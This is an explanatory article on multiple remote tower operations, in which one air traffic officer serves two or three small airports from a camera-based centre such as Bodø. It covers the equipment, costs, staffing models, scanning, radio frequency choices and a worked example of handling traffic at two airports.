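# Multiple remote tower operations: one controller serving several airports

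## What is a remote tower, and when does one person serve several airports?

A remote tower is a facility from which staff provide an airport's air traffic services mainly through cameras and screens instead of windows. It does the same job as the glass cabin at the top of a control tower, but it doesn't have to be near the runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues the main guidance on remote towers. Its *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) allows for distances from hundreds of metres to many kilometres. In Norway, staff in Bodø serve the airport at Førde, 767 kilometres away in a straight line, according to Duestad (2025), in *Utvikling av senter for fjernstyrte tårn for lufttrafikktjenester*, a talk by the head of operations at the Bodø centre.

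A remote tower module is the working position in a remote tower, with its screens, radios and tools. A remote tower centre is a building that houses one or more modules and serves several airports. The operator at a module does the same job as a colleague in an ordinary tower. But because the view of the airport is a video signal, a second airport's signal can be sent to the same module, so one operator can look after two or three quiet airports at once.

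### What the operator does

At an airport with one runway and a few flights a day, an arrival starts before anyone can see the aircraft, when the neighbouring air traffic unit passes on the flight's details. The pilot then calls on the radio, and the operator replies with the runway in use, the wind, the visibility, and the air pressure for setting the altimeter. The pilot also needs to know about other aircraft nearby and about vehicles or people on the manoeuvring area (the runway and taxiways, but not the parking apron).

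If a snowplough is clearing the runway, the operator calls the driver and gets it off in time, then checks the runway for anything left behind, including animals and birds. EASA describes the rest of the arrival as a test case for camera systems, in which the operator spots the aircraft five nautical miles out, recognises it soon enough to give a landing clearance, and follows it through touchdown and taxiing to the apron. At 120 knots, the aircraft flies those five miles in two and a half minutes. During that time the operator also watches for smoke or landing gear that has not come down, and must warn the pilot of either without delay. In an emergency the operator alerts the rescue and firefighting service.

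A departure follows roughly the reverse order. The operator tells the pilot about the runway, the traffic and any dangerous weather in the climb-out area, and coordinates with the unit responsible for the next airspace. SKYbrary's *The FIS Officer* explains that this coordination is mandatory if that unit provides air traffic control, because the flight needs a clearance to enter. To reach the end of a runway with only one entrance, the pilot must then taxi along the runway itself and turn round. EASA points out that a layout that looks simple on a map can therefore keep the runway occupied for longer.

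Each of these tasks is short, but they become difficult when they overlap, partly because two people who transmit on the same radio frequency at once block each other. According to Duestad, flight information staff put aircraft in the air first, then aircraft and vehicles on the runway and taxiways, then weather observations in special conditions, then everything else.

### Controllers and flight information officers

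Controllers and flight information officers (AFIS officers, or AFISOs) both do this work, but they have different powers. A controller issues clearances and instructions that pilots must follow, and is responsible for preventing collisions. A flight information officer gives pilots information, including what other aircraft are doing, and raises the alarm when something goes wrong. The officer does not control the traffic, so the pilot decides whether to land or take off. In the British radio phrases that SKYbrary gives as examples, a controller says "cleared for take-off", while an officer reports that there is no known traffic and adds "take off at your discretion".

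In other respects the two jobs are similar. Both require a licence and a separate validation for each airport, and both use similar equipment. An officer may relay clearances from a controller in a neighbouring unit, and may also have authority over vehicles on the manoeuvring area. EASA found no significant difference in what the two need from a camera system; the amount and complexity of the traffic matter more.

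The difference in powers matters when one person serves two airports. A controller with a landing at one airport can delay an engine start at the other, or slow down an arriving aircraft, to keep the two events apart. EASA notes that flight information officers may not be entitled to do this to the same extent, though they can tell pilots to expect delays or arrange something through a neighbouring unit. An officer therefore has less responsibility for each aircraft than a controller does, but also fewer ways to prevent two aircraft from needing attention at the same time. The live trial that began at Bodø in February 2026 uses flight information officers (Dubois, *Norway’s Avinor Tests Dual Airport Operations For Information Officers*), so its results do not automatically apply to controllers.

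### From the runway to the screen

Amami airport in Japan, which had 8,191 landings in the 2018 fiscal year, is a good example of the equipment used because it is not one of the very quiet airports. Flight information officers have served it from Naha in Okinawa since October 2021. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *JANS started operations of Amami Remote AFIS with advanced equipment* describes the set-up. The airport has fixed cameras, steerable zoom cameras and microphones. In Naha, large displays in front of the desk show a 360-degree panorama, and loudspeakers play the sound of the airport. Other displays show images from the zoom cameras, which serve as binoculars and can automatically follow a flying aircraft.

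The Norwegian version has more sensors. *Avinor Remote Towers* (Duestad, 2023) lists a 360-degree camera, a 360-degree infrared camera, zoom cameras of both types, a laser range finder, and automatic weather sensors. Servers at the airport send the data, along with radio and surveillance signals, over a redundant network to the centre in Bodø. From the module, an operator can also switch the runway lights or aim a signal lamp at an aircraft whose radio has failed.

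Unlike the view through a window, video arrives with a delay. EASA cites an industry standard that limits the time between an event and its appearance on the screen to one second, and leaves the exact figure to a local safety assessment. Limited bandwidth also forces a compromise between resolution and frame rate. High resolution helps the operator detect small objects, while a high frame rate makes it easier to see flashing lights and to notice when an aircraft turns or brakes. Some systems brighten the picture at dusk and dawn, so the operator can see things that are too dark to see at the airport itself.

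According to EASA, operators can still judge depth on a flat screen, though some people believe they can't. Judging depth by the distance between the two eyes works only up to about six metres. Beyond that, people rely on relative size, motion and known landmarks, all of which remain visible on a screen. EASA expects each provider to define what the operator must be able to see at a given airport and to check that the system can show it, but does not expect cameras to match human eyesight exactly.

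### Single mode, sequential operation and multiple mode

In single mode, one module serves one airport at a time. The first Swedish remote tower opened in this mode in 2015, with a module in Sundsvall that served Örnsköldsvik. EASA also counts it as single mode when an operator ends service at one airport and then starts it at another, typically because the first is closing for the day and the second is opening.

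In sequential operation, one operator covers two airports in a shift but never has aircraft moving at both at once. The Norwegian provider Avinor uses this method at Bodø and calls it "advanced sequential". One flight information officer has two modules, each showing one airport. If an aircraft is landing at the first airport, a flight at the second waits until that movement is over.

In multiple mode, one module serves two or more airports at the same time, and aircraft may be moving at more than one of them. For example, a single officer serving Rørvik and Namsos, one of the pairs in the Bodø trial, can have an aircraft on approach to Rørvik while another taxies out at Namsos.

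EASA and CANSO, the trade association of air traffic providers, draw the line between single and multiple mode differently. EASA defines the modes by the module, so two modules with one airport each are both in single mode, even if the same person looks after them. CANSO's *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023) defines them by the person, so any operator who serves more than one airport at the same time is working in multiple mode. Sequential operation can therefore count as either single or multiple mode. Treating it as a separate category is clearer, since the ban on simultaneous movements removes much of what makes multiple mode demanding.

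A centre can serve many airports without operating in multiple mode. It could serve 14 airports with 14 operators at 14 modules, each handling one airport as in an ordinary tower. Press reports tend to lead with the number of airports, which makes this easy to misunderstand. Avinor's *Digital towers* reports 14 airports in service at Bodø, but only eight of them, in four fixed pairs, are part of the multiple mode trial. EASA describes each module as having its own mode, which can change during the day as airports move between modules.

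A controller can also work in multiple mode from an ordinary tower, without a remote tower centre. EASA applies the term to a controller who serves two airports at once by looking out at the local runway and watching a second airport on screens.

### Origins

Remote service predates the cameras that now define it. Japan has provided flight information remotely to very small airports since 1974, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Seminar “Japanese Experience on Remote Information System for Air Navigation” in Brasilia* (2015). At first, officers had only a limited view of the airport. The service later grew to 36 small airports, and Inoue (2022) reports that one officer sometimes handles two of them at once when traffic is low, with a separate video circuit for each.

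The Japanese practice seems to conflict with EASA's statement in March 2023 that nobody had yet put multiple mode into operation. The likely reason is that EASA defines a remote tower as a place where the operator observes the airport mainly through a visual surveillance system, whereas the Japanese officers usually combine radar with video from a zoom camera, a fixed 180-degree camera, or both. Their work is still a precedent for one person informing pilots at two quiet airports, but it is weaker evidence about one person watching two runways.

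The camera-based remote tower originated in Sweden. The state-owned provider LFV set up a test centre in Malmö in 2006 for Ängelholm airport, 100 kilometres away, and moved the work to Sundsvall and Örnsköldsvik in 2012, according to LFV Aviation Consulting's *Operates as a Fully Independent International Civil Aviation Consultancy* (2015). Operational approval came at the end of October 2014, according to LFV's *Remote Tower Services*. On 21 April 2015 the Sundsvall centre took over the service at Örnsköldsvik, and the first regular flight landed at 2:05 that afternoon, AIN's *Sweden's LFV Inaugurates First 'Remote Tower' Operations* (2015) reported. The Sundsvall centre was the first approved remote tower in the world to provide a full airport service using a camera view.

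By then, trials of serving several airports had already begun. SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, ran most of them. SESAR JU reports that LFV and the German provider DFS carried out two exercises in mid-2014 on serving several airports with remote tower technology. In November, Avinor ran a trial from Bodø in which one position covered Røst airport and the heliport at Værøy, both about 100 kilometres away. It used 14 large screens, with 14 cameras at each site.

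This work led to a SESAR concept for serving two "low-density" airports at once. SESAR JU's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* presents it as an extension of the single-airport version. Low density means that usually only one aircraft is moving at a time, and rarely two. Live multiple mode trials at Bodø began more than eleven years after the Røst and Værøy trial.

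## Why do air traffic providers want one person to serve several airports at once?

A quiet airport needs an operator at the desk whenever it is open, however few aircraft use it. Most of the airports served from Bodø have between 5,000 and 10,000 movements (landings and take-offs) a year, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers*. The lower figure is about 14 a day, or one roughly every 70 minutes if the airport is open for 16 hours, and the provider pays the operator for the time in between. When the same person also serves a second airport with the same traffic, the paid time per movement halves.

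How much this lowers total costs depends on the share spent on operators. *Scheduling Air Traffic Controllers at the Remote Tower Center* (Josefsson, Polishchuk and colleagues) cites an estimate that labour makes up as much as 85% of the cost of air traffic services. Copenhagen Economics' *Reducing Costs of Air Traffic Control* (2019) counts only controllers, and only services at and around airports. It gives a much lower share, from 32% at the Danish provider Naviair to 55% at LFV in Sweden.

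### Two airports, staffed separately and together

Suppose two airports are both open from 06:00 to 22:00, and each needs only one operator at a time. Under the shift limits used by Josefsson and colleagues, an operator works at most ten hours, spends at most eight of them at the desk, and never spends more than four at the desk without a break. Suppose also that every operator at the remote centre may serve both airports, and that a third of the staff on the payroll are a reserve for weekends, holidays and illness.

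An ordinary tower needs three operators a day, so two towers need six. With only two operators at a tower, the one who opens at 06:00 has to leave by 16:00 and the one who closes at 22:00 cannot start before noon, so the early operator would have to work from 06:00 to noon without a break.

A remote centre that serves both airports in single mode can manage with five people. Two work the opening shift, two work the closing shift, and the fifth relieves each of them in turn. Multiple mode requires staffing only one desk, so three people can cover both airports.

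The full saving depends on one person always being able to handle the combined traffic. If both airports have a departure at 07:00 and the centre wants a separate operator for each, it needs two people on duty at that hour. Three operators cannot cover that within the shift limits, so the centre has to add a fourth, which cuts the saving by a third.

| Arrangement | Operators on duty per day | Operators employed, with reserve |
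|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary towers | 6 | 10 |
| Remote centre, single mode, shared staff | 5 | 8 |
| Remote centre, multiple mode all day | 3 | 5 |
| Remote centre, multiple mode except around 07:00 | 4 | 6 |

### The Copenhagen Economics study

The consultancy Copenhagen Economics similarly concluded in 2019 that a remote centre saves money only if it serves more than one airport, and achieves its full savings only if it serves them simultaneously. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, quotes this finding in its *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025). IFATCA does not support simultaneous service, but it agrees that cost was the main reason for introducing remote towers.

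Copenhagen Economics did the study for ACR Aviation Capacity Resources, a private Swedish provider that competes for tower contracts. It mainly compared how much small airports would save from remote towers with how much they would save from being free to choose a provider by tender. The study favours tendering, which is in ACR's commercial interest.

The study starts with three countries where airport navigation charges fell after competition was introduced. The falls ranged from 27% to 47%, with Norway in the middle at 37%. The study then calculates how far remote towers would have to cut the cost of controllers to lower a provider's total costs by 37%. For four Nordic providers, the answer is 58% to 88%, even after allowing for savings on controllers' assistants. At LFV, for example, controllers account for 55% of total costs, so cutting their cost by 58% would lower the total by about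 32%. Savings on assistants make up the other five percentage points.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to remote towers because it compares a fall in the price airports pay with a fall in the provider's costs. A tender can lower prices by reducing the provider's profit margin. An airport could also combine the two approaches by putting a remote service out to tender, as acknowledged in the study.

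Copenhagen Economics gives three reasons to doubt that providers could halve their controller costs. The rules at the time did not provide for simultaneous service, irregular flights are hard to plan around, and airports tend to be open at the same times. By its count, 25 or more airports are open together for 16 hours of the day. This overlap is a problem for sequential operation, but it makes simultaneous service more valuable. Norway's live trial has since weakened the objection about rules, at least for flight information officers.

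### SESAR's estimate of 25%

SESAR estimates, more modestly than the worked example, that multiple mode can handle the same traffic as single-mode remote towers with up to 25% fewer controllers. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Small airports benefit from multiple remote tower services* presents this as a result of four real-time simulations and one shadow-mode trial, in which participants follow live traffic without being responsible for it. The European plan for modernising air traffic management lists the same 25% as an expected benefit, in eATM Portal's *Multiple Remote Tower Module*.

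Trials alone probably could not produce such a number. They can show whether one person copes with the traffic of two airports during a session, but the number of people a centre has to employ also depends on opening hours, breaks, and how often it must give an airport its own operator again. Calculating that number requires a roster, and neither SESAR's account of multiple remote towers nor the European plan gives one. If one person served two airports for half the day and two people served them separately for the other half, the saving would be 25%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the estimate is compatible with each airport having its own operator for much of the day.

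In a later cost-benefit analysis, the SESAR Joint Undertaking also expects the saving to come from moving airports between modules as traffic changes. The analysis uses the implementation and operating costs that participants reported for each exercise.

If controllers account for 32% to 55% of costs, employing a quarter fewer would cut total costs by about 8% to 14%. This estimate is rough because the cost shares date from 2016 and describe providers that mostly used ordinary towers. The saving would still be useful to a small airport, but it is far below the 37% that Copenhagen Economics uses as its benchmark.

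### Staffing models from Linköping and LFV

Researchers at Linköping University, usually working with LFV, have worked out rosters from real Swedish flight schedules. In *Configuration and Planning of the Remote Tower Modules*, Andersson Granberg, Axelsson and colleagues looked for the smallest number of modules that could serve 29 airports during one week in October 2013. They limited each module to three airports and six movements an hour, and needed nine or ten modules depending on the day. The three-airport limit largely determines this result, since 29 airports in groups of three need ten modules however light the traffic is.

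Later work focuses on five airports that LFV planned to serve remotely. In *A Step Towards Remote Tower Center Deployment*, Josefsson, Polishchuk and colleagues allowed each module at most two airports and ten movements an hour. Three modules, instead of one for each of the five airports, could then handle the scheduled flights on the busiest day in their sample. Three were still enough when they added a normal number of helicopter, military, training and charter flights. In their worst case, the centre needed a fourth module a third of the time, and they had to limit one airport's military traffic to make the problem solvable.

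A module is only a desk, however, and the larger cost is the people who take turns at it. The shift-scheduling model by Josefsson and colleagues therefore assigns individual controllers to airports for each hour of the day. Its main version minimises Σqᵢ, where qᵢ is 1 if controller i works that day and 0 otherwise. Let xᵢⱼₖ be 1 if controller i serves airport j in hour k, and let mᵢⱼₖ be the number of movements that controller handles there. The central constraints are:

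- Σⱼ xᵢⱼₖ ≤ 2, so nobody serves more than two airports in the same hour.
- Σⱼ mᵢⱼₖ ≤ 10, so nobody handles more than ten movements in an hour.
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼₖ ≥ 1 whenever airport j is open, so every open airport has a controller.
- xᵢⱼₖ = 0 if controller i has no endorsement (validation) for airport j.

The model's remaining constraints are the shift and break limits from the worked example. Josefsson and colleagues ran it on the quietest and busiest days they selected from 2016. Five controllers were enough on the quiet day, 23 July, and eight on the busy day, 19 October. With a separate tower at each airport, the October traffic would have required at least 17 controllers.

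Providers employ more people than the daily minimum, and the five airports kept a reserve of 33% to 45% of their staff. Including this reserve, separate towers would employ 26 to 34 controllers and the remote centre 15, which is 42% to 55% fewer. This reduction is not comparable with SESAR's 25%, because it is measured against ordinary towers and SESAR's is measured against single-mode remote towers. Some of the reduction comes from sharing staff and reserves between airports, which a centre could do without multiple mode. Sharing also evens out seasonal changes in traffic, which varied by 50% to 60% over the year at individual small airports but by only 20% across all five combined.

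Eight controllers is also an optimistic estimate. In one of the eight-controller rosters, people spent 84% of their shift at the desk, while the operational experts consulted by the researchers thought 40% to 70% reasonable. The centre needed ten controllers when desk time was limited to six hours, with no more than three hours without a break. It also needed ten under the original limits if no controller could serve two airports in an hour when both had a movement within the same five minutes. Adding the reserve to those ten gives 19 employees and reduces the saving to between 27% and 44%. Applying both restrictions would require still more people. However, the researchers say that counting two movements within the same five minutes as a clash may be too cautious.

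Rosters with few controllers also require a lot of training. In the first solution for the October day, the average controller worked at 4.5 of the five airports. The model can instead minimise the number of endorsements in use, or the number of times an airport passes from one controller to another, but fewer handovers meant that controllers needed more endorsements.

Clashes between flights are common enough to matter. Dahlberg, Polishchuk and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Cooperation for Improved Predictability and Lower Cost Remote Services*, counted the five-minute slots in 2016 in which two airports both had a movement. The worst pair had 6,473 clashes, and even the best pair had 339, spread over 285 days. They propose that airlines move some flights by a few minutes so that the centre needs fewer modules. They argue that airlines might agree because flights do not keep exactly to schedule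 anyway. But such deviations also weaken the proposal, since a flight that runs ten minutes late can bring back a clash that the new timetable had removed. *Integrating weather impact in air traffic controller shift scheduling* (Hernández-Romero, Josefsson and colleagues, 2022) extended the scheduling research to include weather, which also affects how much work a flight causes.

### Other motives, and the costs

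According to Kongsberg, which supplies the camera system at Bodø, Avinor invested in remote towers mainly to avoid renovating old towers or building new ones. Avinor also expected multiple mode to lower operating costs, with up to three airports per position. It hoped that a remote centre would make recruitment easier and provide a more uniform service.

LFV also advertises flexible opening hours. An airport that wants to stay open for a late flight can ask a centre that already has someone on duty, instead of extending a shift in its own tower. The European Union, which funded much of the research, also wants to keep small airports open. According to CORDIS's *Remote Tower for Multiple Airports*, some remote towns depend on their airport for travel, business and cargo, and shared management, shared training and standard equipment should bring further savings.

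How much an airport saves by not building a tower is disputed. Copenhagen Economics cites two estimates for a new tower, one of €14 million and one of €6–10 million from an LFV report. But it also reports that the towers Swedish airports built at Skellefteå and Torsby cost €1.5 million and €0.7 million. If a simple tower costs so little, a small airport needs staff savings to justify switching to a remote one.

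Several costs remain however many airports one person serves. Every airport needs its own cameras and sensors, and a second data link in case the first fails. IFATCA quotes a 2022 paper by Reuschling and Jakobi, who consider remote tower systems unaffordable for low-revenue airports without air traffic control. Copenhagen Economics adds the cost of protecting the centre against physical and cyber attacks, and argues that airports would need to keep conventional towers as a backup. That would remove much of the saving on buildings. Multiple mode also adds costs, because operators need training for each airport and regular work there to stay qualified, and the centre needs spare modules and staff for when it has to split a pair of airports between two operators.

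The centre at Bodø has 16 working positions for 14 airports, so for now it could give each airport its own position. Avinor plans to expand to 22 airports. Unless it also adds positions, it will then need multiple mode whenever more than 16 airports are open at once. Even at the current size, the trial could save on staff, and a count of officers on duty before and after February 2026 would show by how much. SESAR's account of the trial doesn't include such a count, so the percentages above remain forecasts.

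## How does one person work two or three airports from a single desk?

At Bodø, one flight information officer faces two panoramas, one above the other, each showing a different airport, with a shared display on the desk below. Staff call the panoramas the head-up display, because the officer looks up at them as a tower colleague would look out of the window. They call the desk display the head-down display. Duestad described this module in April 2025, ten months before the live trial began, so some settings may have changed.

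The service and rules at each airport stay the same, and pilots and drivers expect what they got when the officer had only one airport to look after. But according to Duestad, two airports double the number of tasks and three triple it, and more of the tasks come up at the same time.

### The screens and the desk

The cameras cover the full circle around each airport, but the module shows only part of it at a time. In a 2023 talk, Duestad described a 180-degree slot for each airport, with a default view that the centre chooses separately for each one. The operator turns the picture to see the rest. EASA accepts such arrangements if seeing any part of an airport takes no longer than it would in an ordinary tower or in single mode.

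The two slots share 60 degrees of vertical view, and by default each airport gets 30. The operator can change this to 40 and 20 in favour of either airport, for example to follow an aircraft circling high and close to the cameras. The other airport's view then loses a third of its height. Duestad sets no restrictions on this but warns that it can affect how the operator scans the picture, presumably because things are no longer where the operator expects them. The system also has a default camera tilt for each slot size. A third airport is probably added by giving each airport 20 degrees.

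The more complex airport goes at the bottom, probably because the lower panorama is closest to the desk. This gives the operator's eyes the shortest distance to travel between the picture that changes most and its flight data. If the operator moves an airport, the two airports swap places on both the panorama and the desk, so their positions always match.

Operators at Bodø may swap the airports' positions only when little is happening. After a swap they need time to get used to a new scanning pattern, and they can miss information until they do. Simulations with controllers support both allowing swaps and restricting them. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.05-W2-35 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3*, a concept document for centres that move airports between modules, reports that controllers had better awareness of the traffic when they could choose where each airport appeared. It also predicts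 that awareness will suffer if an airport leaves a module and later returns in a different position. No simulation run lasted more than 90 minutes, which is too short to show how a swap affects a scanning habit built up over months.

The desk display shows almost everything except the video. Electronic flight strips, which replaced paper ones, show each flight's call sign, times and status. The surveillance picture, which plots aircraft on a map, is beside them, along with the weather readings and alarms. Each airport has its own set of these, so the display fills up quickly. Operators therefore keep dialogue windows closed until they need them, and each window reopens where it was last closed. Duestad's slides show a desk so full of open windows that effective scanning is impossible.

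A second person may also need to use the desk. For multiple mode, Bodø planned a new role called CO, filled by a colleague who comes in to help. That colleague can be useful straight away only if every module has the same set-up.

Airports often have different equipment, such as runway lights that may work differently, which makes a common desk harder to build. EASA recommends having as few separate controls as possible for the same function and making clear which airport each display and control belongs to. Even the lighting in the room needs thought, since it can be dark at one airport and still light at another.

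A prototype from the supplier Frequentis and the German provider DFS also stacks the panoramas in rows and gives each airport its own flight strips, as Regina Bruzek of Frequentis explains in International Airport Review's *The rise of multi-remote towers* (2021). It adds extra cameras for particular spots on the runway, taxiways and apron, and a planning tool that shows upcoming traffic on a timeline. With such a timeline, a controller can see several minutes ahead that a landing at one airport will coincide with a departure at another, in time to delay one of them.

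### Scanning

Scanning means looking over the panoramas and the desk repeatedly in a regular pattern, so that nothing goes unseen for long. Its purpose is situational awareness, which Duestad explains with a 1995 definition by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator does all three by seeing a snowplough on a runway, remembering that a flight is due to leave, and realising that the two will be in each other's way in four minutes.

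European rules require flight information officers to keep a continuous watch on flights, vehicles and people at their airport. EASA interprets this as continuous awareness, which the operator maintains by scanning. A literal reading would rule out multiple mode, since nobody can look at two runways at once, but EASA points out that even in an ordinary tower nobody can see in all directions at once.

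This is a reasonable reading, but it depends heavily on how often the operator looks back at each place. Suppose a careful look over one airport and its flight data takes 20 seconds. With a second airport of the same kind, the operator takes 40 seconds to get back to the same spot, and in that time an aircraft at 120 knots covers 1.3 nautical miles instead of 0.7. EASA requires every view to be available as quickly as in a tower, but that requirement doesn't cover how often the operator looks at each one.

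The Bodø centre teaches controllers two scanning patterns. In the circular scan, they look round the displays in a loop. In the T-shaped scan, they look across the panorama and then down at the desk. In 2025 Duestad did not yet have enough experience with multiple mode to recommend one over the other, and thought they might suit different situations. The centre was collecting data after simulator exercises and planned to continue in live operation, partly because it wanted to teach scanning more methodically. Duestad considers good scanning important with two airports and essential with three.

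The operator divides attention between the panorama and the desk according to where the aircraft is. When an aircraft has called on the radio but has not yet reached the intermediate fix, a point on the instrument approach several miles before the runway, the guideline is to split attention equally. The aircraft is still too far away for the cameras to be of much use, so the operator follows it on the surveillance picture at the desk, while also watching the panorama because the runway has to be clear when the aircraft arrives. The same principle applies with two airports, but each half of the operator's attention covers two sets of information.

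Operators can also scan less effectively when there is too little traffic. Duestad expects long periods without any aircraft even in multiple mode, and warns that bored or complacent staff stop looking for new information. A second airport shortens those periods, which is a small advantage of multiple mode, but it also gives the operator more to catch up on when traffic returns.

### Which task comes first

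The operator finds tasks by scanning, then ranks them in the usual order for flight information staff: air, runway, weather, everything else. This order comes from single-airport work, but an operator with two airports applies it across both. An aircraft on approach to one airport therefore comes before one taxiing at the other, even if the taxiing pilot called first.

The order does not settle which task comes first within a group. If two aircraft are approaching different airports, for example, the operator has to choose between them, perhaps by taking the one that will land sooner. Duestad expects staff to rank tasks within each group as well as between groups, and considers this more important as the number of tasks grows, because each task then gets less time.

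The lower-priority tasks in the SESAR document include coordinating with neighbouring units, arranging snow clearing and electrical work, talking with meteorologists, diagnosing technical faults, and taking phone calls from pilots who want to file a flight plan. Each of these can wait a few minutes, but may become urgent if left too long. If the plough crew cannot find out when to start, for example, the runway may not be ready for the next arrival.

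The computer can do some of this work. EASA recommends that, in multiple mode, the system automatically exchange flight details with neighbouring units. This would save the controller a phone call for many flights, which matters most when the other airport is busy.

### Radio: separate or cross-coupled frequencies

Each airport has its own radio frequency for talking to aircraft. When one operator takes on two airports, the provider has to decide whether to keep the frequencies separate or link them.

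With separate frequencies, the operator hears both airports, but pilots hear only the transmissions on their own airport's frequency. The operator can reply on one frequency or transmit on both. Pilots are less likely to think a message for the other airport's traffic is meant for them. However, a pilot at airport A cannot hear that the operator is already talking to someone at airport B and may start talking, so the operator hears two voices at once. The operator must also select the right transmitter to reply, or the message goes to the wrong airport and the pilot who needs it does not hear it.

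Cross-coupling links the channels, so that everyone at both airports hears every transmission. Centres that control traffic between airports commonly do this when they combine two sectors of airspace under one controller. A pilot at A now hears the conversation at B and waits for it to end. The operator no longer has to choose a transmitter on the aircraft channels, so can't choose the wrong one. But pilots also hear messages about an airport they may be nowhere near, and one may act on a message meant for someone else.

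As a rough illustration, suppose the conversations at each airport take up 10% of the time and never overlap. On separate frequencies, a pilot at A who listens before speaking avoids the other calls at A but will still interrupt a conversation at B about one time in nine. With cross-coupling, a pilot who listens first interrupts nobody but finds the channel occupied 20% of the time instead of 10%. At quiet airports, avoiding the interruptions is worth the extra waiting. This trade-off gets worse as traffic grows and when a third airport shares the channel.

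Bruzek says the combined frequencies were quite busy in simulations with three airports, but no busier than at a single remote tower with the same total traffic. That is true for the operator, but pilots at a small airport will still notice a difference because they are used to having the frequency nearly to themselves.

EASA says cross-coupling "seems to be" the method preferred in the SESAR trials, and Norway has chosen it for the live trial. Avinor's circular *Implementing of Multiple Operations February 2026* (2026) told pilots they would hear the conversations at the other airport in their pair. Officers would also name the airport in every transmission about the use of a runway. Other radio wording stays standard.

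The names are needed because runway numbers repeat. A runway takes its number from its compass direction, so any runway that points due east is runway 09. If both airports have one, a message about "runway 09" on a linked frequency could refer to either. EASA advises providers to consider adding the airport's name as standard when runway numbers are the same or similar, and suggests they consider having both pilots and operators use it in every transmission. Avinor keeps most messages short and adds the name only where a misunderstanding could put two aircraft on one runway.

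### Vehicles stay on their own channels

For snowploughs, inspection cars and other vehicles, however, EASA reports that the SESAR trials favoured separate channels at each airport. This is probably because cross-coupling helps drivers less than pilots and adds a risk. A driver can usually stop in a safe place and call again, which a pilot on approach can't do, and has little use for news from another airport. A driver who hears another vehicle being cleared onto a runway could also take the permission for their own and drive in front of an aircraft. The drawback of separate channels is that drivers can't hear when the operator is busy with another airport.

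The operator therefore still has to choose a channel when talking to vehicles. EASA suggests giving the vehicles at each airport their own series of call signs, so that those at A start with "A" or "1" and those at B with "B" or "2". When "2-3" calls, the operator knows from the first digit that the vehicle is at B, and a driver at A who hears a message for "2-3" knows it's for someone else. Alternatively, the call sign can include the airport's name.

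Operators at Bodø also have new microphones. With a single transmit button, an operator who wanted to talk to a plough first had to switch from the aircraft frequency to the vehicle frequency on a panel. Imtradex's *Remote Tower* (2024) lists the mistakes that could follow: picking the wrong radio, sending a clearance on it, or accidentally switching off an aircraft frequency and missing a call. The new hand microphones and headsets have two buttons, so the operator can switch from talking to aircraft to talking to vehicles without touching the panel. Avinor and the supplier Indra tested the idea in SESAR trials between 2016 and 2019, and controllers and flight information officers responded well.

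Imtradex, which makes the headset, claims that it improves safety but gives no error counts. The claim is plausible because the new design removes a step in which the errors occurred. However, it solves only part of the problem in multiple mode. Two buttons can separate aircraft from vehicles, but two airports have two vehicle channels, and the operator still has to know which one is live.

### Telling the airports apart

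Two small airports can look alike on a screen, especially in the dark or in snow, when a panorama may show little more than a row of lights. EASA considers it essential that the operator can always tell which is which. The simplest aid is to write the airport's name over the picture. These labels helped in the SESAR trials, and EASA expects them to be most useful in darkness, in poor visibility, and when the weather is similar at both airports.

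Compass marks on the panorama help the operator keep track of direction when the cameras at two airports face different ways. If the camera at A looks north across the runway and the camera at B looks south, an aircraft approaching from the west appears on the left at A and on the right at B. An operator who switches between the two has to mentally rotate one of the pictures each time. With north marked on both, the operator can check the direction at a glance. EASA suggests that a provider could avoid the problem by placing the cameras on the same side of the runway at every airport it plans to combine. This is easier with new masts than with existing ones, and the views will still differ somewhat if the runways point in different directions.

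The system can also overlay the picture with runway and taxiway names, the weather, and labels that follow moving aircraft, so the operator has less reason to look down at the desk. But EASA warns that people come to depend on such labels. If a label fails or appears on the wrong picture, an operator who has relied on it may be worse off than one who never had it.

Sound can draw the operator's attention to a screen they aren't looking at. EASA reports that operators have better situational awareness when each airport's sound comes from the direction of its panorama. It recommends a separate volume control and mute option for each airport, because wind noise from one could drown out an important sound from another.

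On a cross-coupled frequency, the controller cannot tell from the voice alone where the pilot is. The Frequentis system shows on screen which airport a call is coming from, so the controller can find the right flight strip. Bruzek reports that, contrary to expectations, controllers in the trials never mixed up the airports. This is the supplier's own account, published in International Airport Review, and the trials took place largely in simulators. Bodø still treats mixing up airports as one of the new risks of multiple mode.

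### A landing at one airport and a snowplough at the other

This invented example follows the procedures above. An officer at a module like Bodø's serves airports A and B, which both have a runway 09, on cross-coupled frequencies. B is at the bottom because a snowplough is working there. An aircraft is 20 nautical miles from A and flying at a steady 120 knots, so it will land in ten minutes. The officer has authority over vehicles on the manoeuvring area.

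| Minute | What happens at the airports | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot bound for A calls, 20 miles out. | Gives the runway, wind, visibility and air pressure at A, and checks that A's runway is empty. |
| 1 | The plough is halfway along B's runway. | Scans both panoramas and the desk. |
| 2 | A pilot parked at B asks for departure information. | Gives the wind and pressure at B, and reports the plough on the runway. |
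| 3 | The plough driver needs three more minutes. | Arranges this with the driver on B's vehicle channel. |
| 4 | The aircraft bound for A is 12 miles out. | Phones the neighbouring unit for the departing flight's clearance, with an eye on the surveillance picture. |
| 5 | The pilot at B reads the clearance back. | Relays the clearance and checks the readback. |
| 6 | The driver leaves B's runway and reports its condition. | Looks along the runway with the zoom camera for anything left behind. |
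| 7 | The pilot at B starts to taxi. | Reports that B's runway is free, and passes on its condition. |
| 7½ | The aircraft bound for A is five miles out. | Finds it in the upper panorama, checks its landing gear and A's runway, and reports that runway free. |
| 9 | The pilot at B is ready for take-off. The other aircraft is two miles from A. | Tells the pilot at B that there is no known traffic there, then looks back at A. |
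| 10 | One aircraft lands at A as the other takes off from B. | Watches the landing, then the climb-out, then checks that the aircraft at A leaves the runway. |

For the first six minutes, the officer's tasks come one at a time. There is time for the phone call at minute 4 because the arriving aircraft is still 12 miles away. If it were closer, the call would be a poor use of the officer's attention. An automatic exchange of flight data might make the call unnecessary.

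At minute 3, choosing the wrong vehicle channel would send the message to A, where there is no plough. The officer would get no answer, or a puzzled one, and would probably notice the mistake. The mistake would be harder to notice if a vehicle at A had a similar call sign, which the separate call sign series prevent.

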